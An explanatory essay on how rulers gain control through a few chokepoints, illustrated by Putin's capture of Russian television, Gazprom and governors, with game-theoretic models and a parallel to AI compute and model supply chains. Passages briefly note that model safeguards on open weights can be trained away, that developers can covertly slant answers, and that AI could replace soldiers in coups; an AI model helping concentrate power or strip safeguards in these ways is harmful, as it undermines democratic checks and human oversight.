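# Taking power through a few chokepoints: television, energy, regional appointments and AI compute

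## What a chokepoint is, in a state and in the supply of AI

Most countries have thousands of institutions with some power of their own, such as ministries, courts, councils, newspapers, banks and schools. Some elected leaders have gained a lasting hold on the whole country by taking control of a few, usually national television, a dominant energy company and the appointment of regional governors. Vladimir Putin acquired all three in Russia between 2000 and 2008. Political scientists and economists have asked how controlling so few institutions can give a leader such a hold. Artificial intelligence (AI) now raises a similar question, which is whether a leader or a company could gain a hold on a country through the limited number of firms that make the chips, run the data centres and train the models that answer people's questions.

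A chokepoint is an institution, firm or facility that many others depend on and cannot easily replace or bypass. In an interview with Japan SPOTLIGHT (2023), the political scientist Henry Farrell used Australian coal as an example of dependence without a chokepoint. If Australia stopped selling coal to China, Chinese buyers would find it elsewhere at a higher price. A global bank that loses access to the system for clearing dollar payments has no substitute and can no longer operate as a global bank.

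Chokepoints often grow without anyone planning them. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) describes how SWIFT, the messaging service banks use to send each other payment instructions, grew from about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 to some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. It grew because each bank that joined made it more useful to the next. A rival would now need to persuade many banks to leave together. Farrell and Newman claim only that such networks resist change in the short to medium term, so a determined state might still build an alternative.

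Capture means gaining control over what an institution does, by ownership, appointment, payment, law or threat, whether or not its formal status changes. A captured television station may keep its private owner, its licence and most of its staff. *Reflections on Putin and the Media* (Gehlbach, 2010) describes how the Russian state often controlled media through friendly businessmen and economic pressure instead of owning them. It also describes a radio station that stayed critical even though a state-owned company held most of its shares.

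### Denying, directing and drawing

Whoever controls a chokepoint can deny others the service, direct what the service delivers, or draw money or information from it. Farrell and Newman, writing about relations between states, name two effects. In the "chokepoint effect", a government with authority over a hub denies others its use, by limiting or penalising it. In the "panopticon effect", a government collects information from whatever passes through the hub. The name comes from Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people at the centre can watch everyone else. Their scheme concerns payments and internet traffic, and it leaves out directing what a service delivers, which is the main political use of a television channel.

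Denial works quickly, but everybody notices and the holder loses the service's income, so the threat may be more useful than the act. Direction works only while people keep using the service, and a broadcaster that carries nothing but praise for the president will lose its audience. The holder can collect money and information for years without users noticing any change.

Farrell and Newman argue that to do any of this, a state needs suitable laws and agencies as well as a hub on its territory. They found that the United States and its allies could use bank messaging both to collect information and to cut others off. For internet traffic, the United States could oblige companies to hand over information but had no domestic institutions for ordering them to exclude another country. A leader faces a similar limit at home. A president with no legal power to instruct an editor may have to use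 payment or threats instead.

### What each of the classic levers gives its holder

Broadcast media shape what the public knows in common. In *Competitive Authoritarianism* (2010), a comparison of 35 regimes with real but unfair elections, Levitsky and Way observe that independent newspapers in such countries often circulate freely but reach only a small urban elite. Television and radio reach nearly everyone, so people who learn of a scandal there know that everyone else has seen it too, which makes it politically different from a scandal that only some thousands have read about.

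An energy monopoly gives its holder money, because almost every household and firm pays it, and dependants, because it can grant or withhold contracts, jobs and cheap supply. In Levitsky and Way's general account, which is not specific to energy, governing parties use their discretion over credit, licences and state contracts to enrich friendly firms, which then pay back part of the gain, and to punish businesses that fund the opposition. While it governed Taiwan, the Kuomintang made $200 million to $500 million a year from its party businesses and outspent its opponents at elections by more than 50 to 1.

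The power to appoint regional governors brings control over local administration and helps win votes. An elected governor answers to local voters and may build a rival political machine, whereas an appointed one answers to whoever can dismiss them. Governors commonly oversee budgets, local officials, and the staff of schools and hospitals, whose help a governing party wants at election time. According to Levitsky and Way, incumbents' campaigns in Belarus, Russia and Ukraine enlisted teachers and doctors as well as bureaucrats.

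The three levers leave out the law (pliant courts, prosecutors and tax inspectors), which Levitsky and Way list alongside resources and media as the things that tilt a contest. V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026*, a survey by a research institute in Gothenburg that scores political institutions, lists 44 countries moving towards autocracy. Governments in 32 of them resorted to media censorship, the most common tactic. V-Dem ranks the rule of law and the checks on executive power as the next most common target. These counts show what governments try but don't measure how well it works, and censorship includes much besides taking over a broadcaster.

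### Gradual capture and coups

The leader who gains control of these chokepoints usually holds office already, unlike the plotters of an ordinary coup. *On Democratic Backsliding* (Bermeo, 2016) defines a coup as an illegal attempt by the military or other state elites to oust a sitting executive. In an executive coup, or self-coup, a freely elected president suspends the constitution and takes full power all at once. Bermeo counted five of these in the 1990s but only one in a democracy between 2000 and 2013, in Niger. They have given way to what she calls executive aggrandizement, in which an elected leader weakens the checks on the office one by one, through new laws, referendums, or courts and assemblies with a friendly majority. No one is removed from office by force, and each step can pass as the wish of the voters.

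Democratic backsliding is the wider term, which Bermeo uses for any state-led weakening or elimination of the institutions that sustain a democracy, including coups. Other scholars use it only for the gradual weakening of democratic institutions by an elected government, and this narrower sense fits the capture of chokepoints. Such capture is hard to oppose partly because it is slow. The sale of a television channel, or a new rule on how governors get their posts, doesn't give opponents a date and a plain breach of the law to rally against, as a coup does.

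Backsliding can lead to competitive authoritarianism, a regime in which elections are real but heavily tilted towards the incumbent. Since incumbents have some advantage everywhere, Levitsky and Way call the playing field uneven only when there is widespread partisan abuse of state institutions, systematic favour to the incumbent, and serious damage to the opposition's ability to organise and compete. The opposition still campaigns openly and occasionally wins, whereas under full authoritarianism it has no viable legal route to executive power. Levitsky and Way counted 33 competitive authoritarian regimes in 1995, and their later article *The New Competitive Authoritarianism* reports new ones in countries with strong democratic institutions. A leader can therefore control a country by becoming unlikely to lose the next election, which is much easier than controlling everything in it.

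### How an AI answer reaches a user

Suppose someone asks a writing assistant on a phone to summarise a new law. The application adds its own instructions to the question and sends both over the internet, either to the company that developed the model or to a cloud provider, which rents out computing capacity in its data centres. There the request goes to a group of accelerators, chips designed for the calculations AI models need. Their memory holds the model's parameters, billions of numbers set during training. The accelerators compute the reply a fragment at a time, and the text returns by the same route.

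The exchange takes seconds but depends on a long chain of suppliers. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) describes this chain as a network of organisations, in which one firm is upstream of another if it provides something the other's AI work needs. The firms far upstream include chip designers such as Nvidia, manufacturers such as TSMC, and ASML, whose machines print the most advanced chips. The application and its users are at the downstream end. Different people can cut off supply at each step.

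| Step | Who can interrupt it | What stops |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design and manufacture | The firms; governments that license exports of chips, chipmaking machines or minerals | New and replacement capacity; installed chips keep running |
| Data centre and electricity | The site's owner; the grid operator; authorities that grant power and water permits | All computing at the site if power fails; expansion if a permit does |
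| Cloud provider | The provider; a government with jurisdiction over it | The customer's work on that cloud |
| Model developer | The developer; a government with jurisdiction over it | Access to the developer's own service, for a user, a firm or a whole country |
| Application | Its maker; app stores; network operators | That product, though users may have others |

Upstream steps matter out of proportion to their cost. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, explains this with a standard result from the economics of production. Let C be the cost of making one unit of a product, p the price of an input and x the amount of it in each unit. The input's share of the cost is θ = px/C, and a 1 per cent rise in its price raises the product's cost by about θ per cent. Gallium, a metal used in chips, has a tiny θ. If it were one-thousandth, doubling the price of gallium would add about 0.1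 per cent to the cost of the chip. But the chip cannot be made without gallium. The danger is therefore losing the input altogether, usually through an export control, a rule that requires a government licence to sell a good, technology or service to foreigners. China began requiring such licences for gallium in 2023 and banned its export to the United States the following year.

Electricity sets a slower limit on the supply of AI. Large AI sites draw tens to hundreds of megawatts, and *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) argues that grid capacity, cooling and water determine where they can exist. The paper distinguishes legal sovereignty (jurisdiction and formal ownership) from operational sovereignty (the ability to run the systems in practice). A government may have every legal power over an AI company and still lack the substations to keep its models running. Akimitsu reports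 that a typical new US power plant waits about five years for a grid connection, up from less than two in 2008. Whoever controls the grid therefore also has some influence over AI.

The cloud provider can use its position in the most ways. Developers rent from it because a data centre for tens of thousands of accelerators has such a high upfront cost. According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a provider can learn from billing records and basic technical data who the customer is and how much compute (processing capacity) a job has used, and can probably develop ways to tell whether the job is training a model or running one. It cannot check finer details, such as the kind of training data, without direct access to the customer's code and data. It can also restrict a customer's capacity or refuse to host a model. Heim and colleagues propose that providers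 use these abilities to help regulators, but anyone who could give the provider orders could use them too.

Companies further downstream can direct what a model says. A developer can change its answers through additional training or through standing instructions that users never see, and an application's maker can add its own instructions. Both also handle the text of users' questions, so they are a better place than the companies upstream for learning what people think and want.

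Cen and colleagues stress that one firm often handles several of these steps. A cloud provider may also train models and distribute applications, so an order to it reaches three steps at once. Longer chains can be interrupted at more points. For example, the data from Cen and colleagues include a report that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, used OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft's Azure cloud, an arrangement that either American company could have ended.

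### Training, serving and open weights

Training is the computation that produces a model's parameters. Serving, also called inference, means running the finished model on request. Cruzes compares their physical requirements. A large training run needs thousands of accelerators working in step, along with extreme amounts of power and cooling, and an operator cannot easily move it to another site. Serving runs continuously in many places, and operators can copy it from one data centre to another, though it works best near its users.

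A developer denied its training cluster cannot build its next model, but its current one still works. If it is denied serving capacity, users notice within minutes, but the developer has a fair chance of restoring the service elsewhere if another provider has spare accelerators. When control is used to direct a model's answers instead, a slant introduced in training stays with the model wherever it is used, while one introduced through standing instructions can be added or removed in an afternoon.

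An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the parameters, so that anyone with enough hardware can run it. The developer permanently gives up the power to deny access to the model, because nobody can recall it after release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes this, and adds that users can remove the model's safeguards with further training. The developer also cannot see what people ask the model when they run it on their own machines. The better the open-weight alternatives are, the more they weaken a closed developer's position, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put them less than a year behind the leading closed models.

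However, open weights change nothing further upstream. A ministry that has downloaded a model can keep using it after a quarrel with the developer, provided it has its own accelerators and electricity. Someone with only a phone will usually still need an app and a company willing to host the model.

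## Models of why control of a few institutions can be enough

A government that controls national television still faces courts, opposition parties and thousands of officials who could refuse its orders. Formal models help explain why those checks often fail to stop it. Most are simple enough to work through with small numbers, which also shows what they leave out. The numbers in the examples below are invented.

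### The price of silence

*Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand?* (Besley and Prat, 2006) models how a government without the power to censor can keep voters ignorant. The incumbent is either good or bad, and voters have to decide on re-election before they can tell which, because the results of a war or a large public investment take years to appear. If the incumbent is bad, the country's media outlets obtain proof of this with probability q. The government then privately offers each outlet cash or a favour in return for silence. Voters re-elect the incumbent unless they see bad news, and a single outlet can inform them all.

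An outlet that publishes a story earns money from its audience. If m outlets publish, each earns a/m, where a is what one outlet would earn by publishing alone. To silence all n outlets, the government must pay each at least a, rather than the a/n each would earn if they all published. Silencing only some of them is worthless to the government, so an outlet that receives an offer can infer that the government expects all the others to accept. If they do, that outlet could refuse, publish alone and earn a.

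The government captures the media if

n ≤ r / (τa), which is the same as nτa ≤ r.

Here n is the number of outlets and r is what staying in office is worth to the incumbent. The transaction cost τ is what the government must spend to give an outlet one dollar's worth of benefit. Besley and Prat expect τ to be lowest for state-owned media, fairly low for a channel whose owner has other businesses that a minister can help, and highest for private outlets with many shareholders.

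If there are five television channels, a is $12 million, τ is 1 and r is $100 million, silencing the channels costs the government $60 million. That is less than office is worth, so the government buys their silence. Together the five channels would have earned only $12 million by publishing, a fifth of what the government pays them. With nine channels, silence would cost $108 million, more than office is worth, and the government would buy none. With five channels and τ at 2, it would cost $120 million, and the media would again stay free.

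In this model, no incumbent loses office when the media are captured. When the media are free, voters remove the incumbent with probability q(1 − γ), where q is the probability that the media expose a bad incumbent and γ is the probability that a politician is good. If q and γ are both one half, a quarter of incumbents lose office. Better investigative technology raises q but does not by itself protect the media from capture, because q does not appear in the capture condition.

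Besley and Prat add several complications to their model, and some of them make capture harder to recognise from outside. The government may be unable to pay every outlet if new ones can enter cheaply. If entry costs more, it can afford to silence the whole market, and some outlets enter just to collect the bribe. In another version, outlets choose how much to spend on investigation and the government pays only those that have found something, so an outlet may be unbribed because it has found nothing. Another version lets bad incumbents choose how much to steal. Good reporting then deters theft and leaves less to report, so a country without scandals may have either excellent media or captured media.

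The government can also offer outlets access instead of money. An exclusive interview keeps an outlet silent if it is still worth more than *a* to that outlet when all its rivals have been given one too.

As evidence, Besley and Prat compare 88 countries. Where the state held at least 30 per cent of the newspaper market, the chief executive had been in office for 12.4 years on average, against 5.2 years elsewhere, and corruption was 1.2 points higher on a scale from 0 to 6. Countries with a few dominant newspapers also had longer-serving chief executives and more corruption than the rest. These figures do not cover television, and Besley and Prat do not treat them as proof of cause. A ruler who has lasted twelve years has also had more time to acquire newspapers.

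The model assumes that outlets publish only what they can prove, and that the government pays but never threatens. Threats would reduce the bribes needed. Suppose a channel would earn $12 million by being the only one to publish. If it would also lose a licence worth $10 million, it would gain only $2 million by publishing, and a bribe of that size would be enough to keep it silent. The model's clearest prediction is that a government bribes either every outlet that has damaging evidence or none of them. A government that regularly bribed most of these outlets, let another widely watched one publish, and kept winning elections would contradict the model.

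AI companies fit the model only loosely. People rarely choose an assistant because it broke a story, so *a* may be small for these companies, which would make their silence cheap to buy.

### Hold-up power and spare votes

Television is expensive to silence because the government has to bribe every channel. If four channels take the money and the fifth broadcasts the story, the government has wasted the $48 million it paid the four. Each channel therefore has hold-up power, which is the bargaining power it gets from being able to defeat the plan by refusing alone.

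In Besley and Prat's model, the government makes take-it-or-leave-it offers, so in the example it pays $60 million for something worth $100 million and keeps the remaining $40 million. Owners who could bargain would want part of that. If the government and the five owners split the $40 million equally, each would get about $6.7 million, and the government's total bill would rise to about $93 million.

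Suppose the same government has 47 of the 100 seats in a legislature and needs 51 votes for a law worth $100 million to it, as much as the silence of television. Ten opposition members would each change sides for $200,000, the value they put on their reputations. If one of them held out for $5 million, the government could buy a colleague's vote instead. It can therefore get the four votes it needs for $800,000, whereas it has no substitute for a television channel that holds out.

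If the government buys only the four votes it needs, each seller has the same kind of bargaining power as a television owner. Any one of them could threaten to defect on the morning of the vote, when it is too late to recruit a replacement, and demand millions. A fifth vote costs another $200,000 and removes this threat, since the government can then lose any one member and still win. In *How to Subvert Democracy*, McMillan and Zoido (2004) base this argument on a bargaining game published by Stole and Zwiebel in 1996, and use it to explain why Peru's secret police paid far more for television channels than for politicians or judges.

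A buyer may also want spare votes to guard against a rival. Groseclose and Snyder's *Buying Supermajorities* (1996) studies two buyers who move in turn, where the loser always gets a last chance to break up the winner's majority. If five legislators care only about money, and a rival will spend up to $6 million to win back enough of them to block a law, the first buyer has to make winning them back too expensive.

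| Votes bought | Votes the rival must win back | Payment needed for each | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | $6 million | $18 million |
| 4 | 2 | $3 million | $12 million |
| 5 | 3 | $2 million | $10 million |

Buying everyone costs least here because the rival must spread the same money over more people. Banks (2000), in *Buying Supermajorities in Finite Legislatures*, found an error in Groseclose and Snyder's condition for when buying a bare majority is best. Groseclose and Snyder (2000), in *Vote Buying, Supermajorities, and Flooded Coalitions*, corrected the condition by adding an assumption. The arithmetic in the table does not depend on that condition.

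A government that wants to keep a story off television can't protect itself in this way, because it needs all five channels and there are no extra channels to buy. An opposition businessman willing to pay $25 million to get the story on air needs only one. The government would have to match his offer at all five, at a cost of $125 million, and would give up.

McMillan and Zoido also argue that television matters more than the other checks on a government. They write the value of control as V(M, J), where M is 1 if the ruler controls the media and 0 if not, and J is the same for the judiciary. They propose that V(1, 0) is positive, V(1, 1) is larger, and V(0, 1) is zero, so controlling the courts is valuable only if the ruler also controls television. This proposal is their interpretation of Peru and does not follow from the bargaining model. A ruler who survived for years with obedient judges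 and hostile national television would be a counterexample.

The hold-up argument assumes that sellers act separately, but a disciplined party that bargains as a bloc has hold-up power just as a channel does. A simpler explanation for the high prices paid to television owners is that they are richer than judges, so small sums don't tempt them. McMillan and Zoido consider this explanation but think it incomplete. One could test the two explanations by looking at cases in which rich sellers were easy to replace or poor ones were indispensable. If prices followed wealth in those cases, the hold-up account would be wrong.

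In AI, the number of companies that must cooperate with a government depends on its aim. A government that wanted to deny its opponents the use of AI models would need every adequate provider to refuse them, and open-weight models make that harder. To stop a rival country from expanding its production of the most advanced chips, the government might need only ASML to refuse to supply that country.

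### Acting only if others will

Hiding a scandal matters because citizens might act on it together. McMillan and Zoido draw on the political scientist Barry Weingast, who argued in 1997 that a constitution holds when a government expects many people to react to a breach. No citizen can enforce the constitution alone, and each one's best action depends on what she expects the others to do.

Suppose a citizen gains 3 from joining a protest that succeeds, loses 5 from joining one that fails, and gets 0 from staying at home. If p is her estimate of the chance that enough others will come for it to succeed, she joins when 3p > 5(1 − p), or p > 5/8. Citizens therefore all join if they all expect a crowd, and all stay at home if none of them expects one, however angry they are.

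Information alone may not be enough to change p. A national broadcast also creates what game theorists call common knowledge, because viewers know everyone else has seen it too. This changes the conclusion of Besley and Prat's model, in which any outlet can inform the whole electorate. A small newspaper can inform its readers without giving them any reason to expect a crowd, so a ruler may be able to leave it alone.

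The argument assumes that people gain something by taking part. If a citizen would benefit just as much from the government's fall without taking part, she may stay at home even when she is sure that others will march, and a broadcast will not help. In Weingast's account, differing interests also make joint action harder, because a ruler can mistreat one group while others still benefit from the government.

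Officers face a similar choice during a coup. Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014) treats coups as coordination games, situations where each person has a reason to do what the others are doing (Good Authority, *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*). Earlier scholars had compared coups to battles, which the stronger side wins, or to elections, which the more popular side wins. Orbach's *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017) summarises Singh's case against both comparisons. Soldiers on each side want to avoid a civil war, so the losers usually surrender or flee. Most of the officers Singh interviewed in Ghana said their political beliefs had little to do with whom they supported. They looked for the side that was likely to win, out of self-interest and responsibility for their soldiers.

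This would explain why plotters hurry to the main radio or television station. They need to persuade other officers that the coup has already succeeded, and whether it is justified hardly matters. If enough officers believe the announcement, the coup does succeed. Sutton (2016), in *Seizing Power*, reports that Singh calls this "making a fact".

Singh's evidence includes 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with participants, according to the book's description on AbeBooks. Anderson (2016), in *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups*, quotes Singh's definitions. A coup attempt is an explicit action by part of the military, police or security forces meant to overthrow the government. It succeeds if it displaces the government for at least a week and the new government is substantively different.

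Singh found that coups led by senior officers succeed more often, and that a coup's outcome is linked to the outcomes of earlier coups in the same country. Both findings fit the theory, since a general's announcement is more believable than a sergeant's and past successes make another seem likely. But Sutton points out that the statistical case rests only on these two correlations, and generals also command more troops, which could explain the first. Orbach adds that seven of the eight case studies come from Ghana.

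The eighth case, the Soviet coup attempt of August 1991, is the best evidence for the theory. The plotters had much more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters, but Yeltsin's side spread the story that soldiers were deserting the coup in large numbers. The plotters became almost certain that their troops would disobey, and called off an attack on the parliament at the last moment.

Other cases are less favourable. Beth Rabinowitz, in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, notes that plotters in Ghana in 1967 controlled the messages but failed when loyal middle-ranking officers arrested them. Orbach describes a revolt of more than a thousand soldiers in Tokyo in February 1936. Some undecided officers seemed ready to join until the emperor ordered the army to put the revolt down. Because the army regarded him as divine, every officer could then expect the others to obey. That expectation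 depended on ideology, which Singh considers unimportant.

In Turkey in 2016, soldiers occupied the state broadcaster and had a newsreader announce the coup. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan then addressed the country through an aide's phone, and crowds surrounded the tanks. On WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition*, Singh said that plotters once needed only to take the main broadcasting facility, but that cable and satellite have complicated this. He also thought that an anonymous statement read by a newsreader lacked credibility. He may be right, but a theory is hard to refute if it can explain every failed broadcast as a badly made one. A fairer test would compare coups with similar forces and leaders, including some where the plotters held the station and some where they didn't. If holding it made no difference to the outcome, that would be strong evidence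 against the theory.

A ruler already in office has an easier task than coup plotters, who must make people expect within hours that the ruler will fall. The ruler only has to stop that expectation from forming. Both need many people to obey them, which is why writers on AI-enabled coups worry about machines that could replace soldiers and officials.

### Allies who cannot be sure

Ministers, generals and party bosses are better placed than the public to stop a ruler, and they can act without a crowd. *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), by the political scientist Milan Svolik, examines why they often don't act. Even so, insiders removed about two-thirds of the dictators who lost power unconstitutionally after the Second World War.

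In Svolik's account, the ruler's allies can't see clearly what the ruler is doing. A dismissed minister may really have been corrupt. If a state company pays its patrons less this year, the ruler may have taken the money or prices may have fallen. Since allies can lose everything if a rebellion fails, they rebel only when they are fairly sure the ruler is acting against them. The ruler can therefore take a little at a time, and each gain that goes unpunished makes a later rebellion less likely to succeed.

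A simplified example shows how this builds up. Suppose an ally's position is worth 10 while the ruler shares power and 3 once the ruler has taken over. A rebellion restores the 10 with probability s and otherwise leaves the ally with nothing. Something suspicious happens, and the ally believes with probability p that it is part of a takeover. On average, waiting is worth 10 − 7p and rebelling is worth 10s.

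If s is 0.6, the ally rebels when p is above 0.57. If the ruler makes a few gains without facing a rebellion and s falls to 0.4, the ally rebels only when p is above 0.86. Once s is below 0.3, the ally will not rebel even when the takeover is certain. Svolik calls a regime at this last stage an established autocracy, as opposed to a contested one, in which allies can still credibly threaten to remove the ruler.

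Chokepoints suit this method because a ruler can usually give an innocent reason for taking control of one, such as rescuing an indebted broadcaster or fighting corruption in the regions. By the time the pattern is clear, the ruler may control the money and appointments that the allies would need to resist.

Svolik assumes that allies would act sooner if they had better information. He argues that regular meetings of a party committee or council help them by making it harder for the ruler to conceal a grab for power. His account would look wrong if rulers who faced such bodies accumulated personal power just as easily as others. It would also fail if allies commonly had clear evidence early and still did nothing, because fear or a share of the proceeds would then be the better explanation. Svolik studies dictatorships, where rebels risk prison or death. An elected leader's allies can usually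 resign or vote against the leader at much lower risk, so ambiguous evidence alone explains less of their silence.

### Hubs and legal authority

In Farrell and Newman's theory of "weaponized interdependence", the parties are states and the chokepoint is a hub in an international network. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines the term as a condition in which an actor can exploit its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage over others.

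A network consists of nodes, such as banks, and the ties between them. Hubs, the nodes with the most ties, grow partly because a large network is more useful to join. Farrell and Newman give two further reasons. If newcomers are even slightly more likely to connect to a node that already has many ties, a few nodes end up with most of the connections. Central nodes also learn more from the traffic they carry, which attracts more partners. Earlier scholars, including Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, expected global networks to develop several hubs and connections to spread more evenly over time.

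Controlling a hub gives a state more leverage over an opponent than having a large market does. If a country closes its own market to an opponent, the opponent can still deal with everyone else. But excluding the opponent's banks from SWIFT, the main bank messaging service, cuts them off from partners all over the world.

The state must also have physical or legal authority over the hub. SWIFT has its headquarters near Brussels, and in 1992 it refused to give records to an international body that fights money laundering, saying it was only a carrier, like a telephone operator. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury demanded data by subpoena. SWIFT kept a copy of its records in Virginia, which made the demand especially hard to refuse, and it complied in secret for years.

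Farrell and Newman expect states that share authority over a hub to need each other's help. In 2012 the European Union, under American pressure, banned messaging services for listed Iranian banks, and SWIFT disconnected them. In 2018 the United States threatened SWIFT with sanctions over Iran, and SWIFT removed key Iranian institutions despite the EU's objections, saying that it was protecting the stability of the financial system. Partial authority over SWIFT and a credible threat were apparently enough for the United States to succeed without the EU's help.

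A government may have no authority over the hub when its citizens use AI models that run in foreign data centres. It can block access, but it can't easily direct the models' answers or read the records.

Farrell and Newman acknowledge that using a hub as a weapon encourages others to leave it. After the United States excluded the Chinese telecommunications firm ZTE from its supply chains, China began to reconsider its dependence on foreign chips, and European politicians responded to the Iran dispute by discussing their own payment channel.

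Farrell and Newman use two cases, bank messaging and the internet, to check whether their theory is plausible. The United States was dominant in both. The theory would be wrong if networks generally evened out, as Keohane and Nye expected, or if states with no authority over a hub could exploit it just as well as states with authority. It would also count against the theory if excluded countries could escape quickly and easily. Slow escapes are harder to judge, because Farrell and Newman expect hubs to last only for the "short to medium term" and do not say how many years that is.

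## Russia, 2000 to 2008: television, Gazprom and the governors

When Vladimir Putin became president in May 2000, most Russians got their news from three national television networks, and the Kremlin could fully rely on only one of them, the state-owned RTR. The state also owned most of ORT, but the businessman Boris Berezovsky controlled what it broadcast. NTV belonged mainly to Media-Most, the holding company of the businessman Vladimir Gusinsky. Gazprom, the gas monopoly, paid more tax than any other company, yet its managers ran it largely as they liked. Regional governors were elected and sat in the upper house of parliament, the Federation Council, where they could block laws.

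By the time Putin handed over the presidency in 2008, the television networks, Gazprom and the governors all answered to the Kremlin. He pursued control of all three at once, using a different legal method in almost every case.

| Date | Step | Legal form |
|---|---|---|
| May 2000 | Putin creates seven federal districts, each with his own envoy | Presidential decree |
| June–July 2000 | Prosecutors jail Gusinsky, who then agrees to sell his media to Gazprom | Fraud case; private contract |
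| July 2000 | Governors lose their seats in the Federation Council | Federal law |
| By February 2001 | Berezovsky's stake in ORT goes to a businessman loyal to Putin | Sale of shares |
| April 2001 | Gazprom takes over NTV | Shareholders' vote |
| May 2001 | Alexei Miller replaces Rem Vyakhirev as head of Gazprom | Board vote |
| January 2002 | TV6, Berezovsky's other channel, closes | Court-ordered liquidation |
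| 2003–2007 | The oil company Yukos loses its assets, mostly to state-owned Rosneft | Tax claims, auctions, bankruptcy |
| December 2004 | The president gains the power to choose governors | Federal law |

### How a debt became a television channel

NTV began in 1993 and became known for its critical reporting of the first war in Chechnya. In 1996 it joined the other national channels in backing President Boris Yeltsin's re-election, and that June Gazprom bought 30 per cent of it. Gazprom later guaranteed two loans to Media-Most, of $262 million and $211 million. In *After the Battle*, the television critic Galina Chermenskaya quotes Alfred Kokh, who ran Gazprom's media subsidiary at the time of the takeover. According to Kokh, Media-Most gave the state its loyalty, the state in return told Gazprom to lend Gusinsky money, and Gazprom agreed on condition that nobody asked about its affairs.

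The debt was harmless while NTV and the Kremlin were on good terms, but in 1999 Gusinsky backed Putin's rivals for the presidency. *The Russian Media* (Gehlbach, Lokot and Shirikov, 2022) reports that NTV's puppet show portrayed Putin as an evil gnome, and that the pro-Kremlin party did worse in the 1999 election in areas that received the channel.

Investigators searched Media-Most's offices within a week of Putin's inauguration. On 13 June 2000 prosecutors jailed Gusinsky on suspicion of cheating the state out of a television channel worth $10 million. The European Court of Human Rights described what followed in *Case of Gusinskiy v. Russia* (2004). While Gusinsky was in custody, the acting press minister, Mikhail Lesin, offered to drop the charges if he sold Media-Most to Gazprom at a price Gazprom would choose. Gusinsky was released after three days but could not leave the country, and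 he signed the contract on 20 July. An annex, which Lesin also signed, made the deal conditional on an end to the prosecution. It also required Media-Most's owners and executives not to make public statements that might discredit state institutions. Six days later the investigator closed the case, citing the transfer of shares to a state-controlled company as one of his reasons. Gusinsky left Russia the same day, and Media-Most then refused to honour the contract, saying he had signed it under duress.

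The Court accepted that investigators had reasonable grounds to suspect Gusinsky of fraud. But it found that Russia had used the criminal case as a bargaining tool in a business deal, and so had broken Article 18 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which forbids a state to restrict someone's rights for a hidden purpose. The Russian government did not dispute that the annex linked the prosecution to the sale, or that a minister had signed it.

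After the contract failed, Gazprom pursued the debt. In September 2000 it asked prosecutors to investigate how Media-Most had spent the loans. The two companies then reached a settlement that, according to Chermenskaya, raised Gazprom's stake in NTV from 30 to 46 per cent. Media-Most pledged another 19 per cent as collateral for the $262 million loan. It planned to sell this stake to Western investors and repay Gazprom, but on 25 January 2001 a bailiff froze the shares, so Media-Most could neither sell them nor vote with them. Chermenskaya concludes that Gazprom, or whoever was behind it, wanted the company more than the money.

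Gazprom called a shareholders' meeting for 3 April, which Media-Most boycotted. With only 46 per cent of NTV's shares, Gazprom could not form a quorum alone. Zolotov (2001), in *NTV Managers Ousted in Gazprom Coup*, reports that an American investment fund, until then seen as Gusinsky's ally, contributed its 4.5 per cent, which raised the total to 50.44 per cent. With this small stake, the fund could block the takeover or demand concessions for supporting it. Kokh said that the new general director, the American banker Boris Jordan, was a compromise between Gazprom and the fund. NTV's existing director arrived with a court order banning the meeting, but learned that the same judge had reversed it.

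On 14 April Gazprom's managers occupied NTV's studios. More than 40 people resigned, according to *Gazprom occupies NTV headquarters*, a bulletin from the Committee to Protect Journalists. Over the next three days Gazprom also removed the staff of Media-Most's daily newspaper and dismissed the editor of its weekly magazine, *Itogi*.

Gazprom's officials insisted that they were only collecting a debt, and Media-Most did still owe Gazprom money. But CPJ's *State takeover of news outlets threatens press freedom* (2001) points out that *Itogi* was profitable, so money could not explain its editor's dismissal. In Chermenskaya's account, Gazprom also changed its position suddenly. It denied having any complaint against Gusinsky as late as 15 June 2000, and reconsidered after Putin publicly asked why it was still paying Gusinsky's debts. The European Court's judgment puts the start of the quarrel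 earlier, before the search of Media-Most's offices. Kokh said that prosecutors had confronted Gazprom's board with one scandal after another until it decided to get its money back from Gusinsky. Prosecutors therefore put pressure on Gazprom, which used the debt to take the channel.

### ORT and TV6

The state owned a majority of ORT's shares but did not control its news. In August 2000 the submarine *Kursk* sank with 118 men aboard, and ORT blamed Putin for their deaths. Gehlbach repeats a journalist's account of a meeting soon afterwards at which Putin told Berezovsky, "I personally am going to run ORT." Putin's chief of staff later confirmed in a London court that he had met Berezovsky in late August, according to a transcript in Pravo.ru's *Day 25*. If the quotation came from Berezovsky, its exact wording is doubtful, because the judge in that case called him an "inherently unreliable"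 witness, as RFE/RL reported.

Berezovsky fled to France on 30 October 2000, according to *Berezovsky v Abramovich* (Gloster, 2012), a summary of the judge's ruling. Roman Abramovich, an oil magnate on good terms with the Kremlin, bought Berezovsky's 49 per cent of ORT, for $170 million according to a Moscow Times column, *You Shouldn't Lie, Mr. Berezovsky* (2012). *Russia*, CPJ's survey of Putin's first year, reports that Abramovich immediately announced that the Kremlin could name all 11 directors. The shares passed from one private owner to another, and the state's own holding did not need to change.

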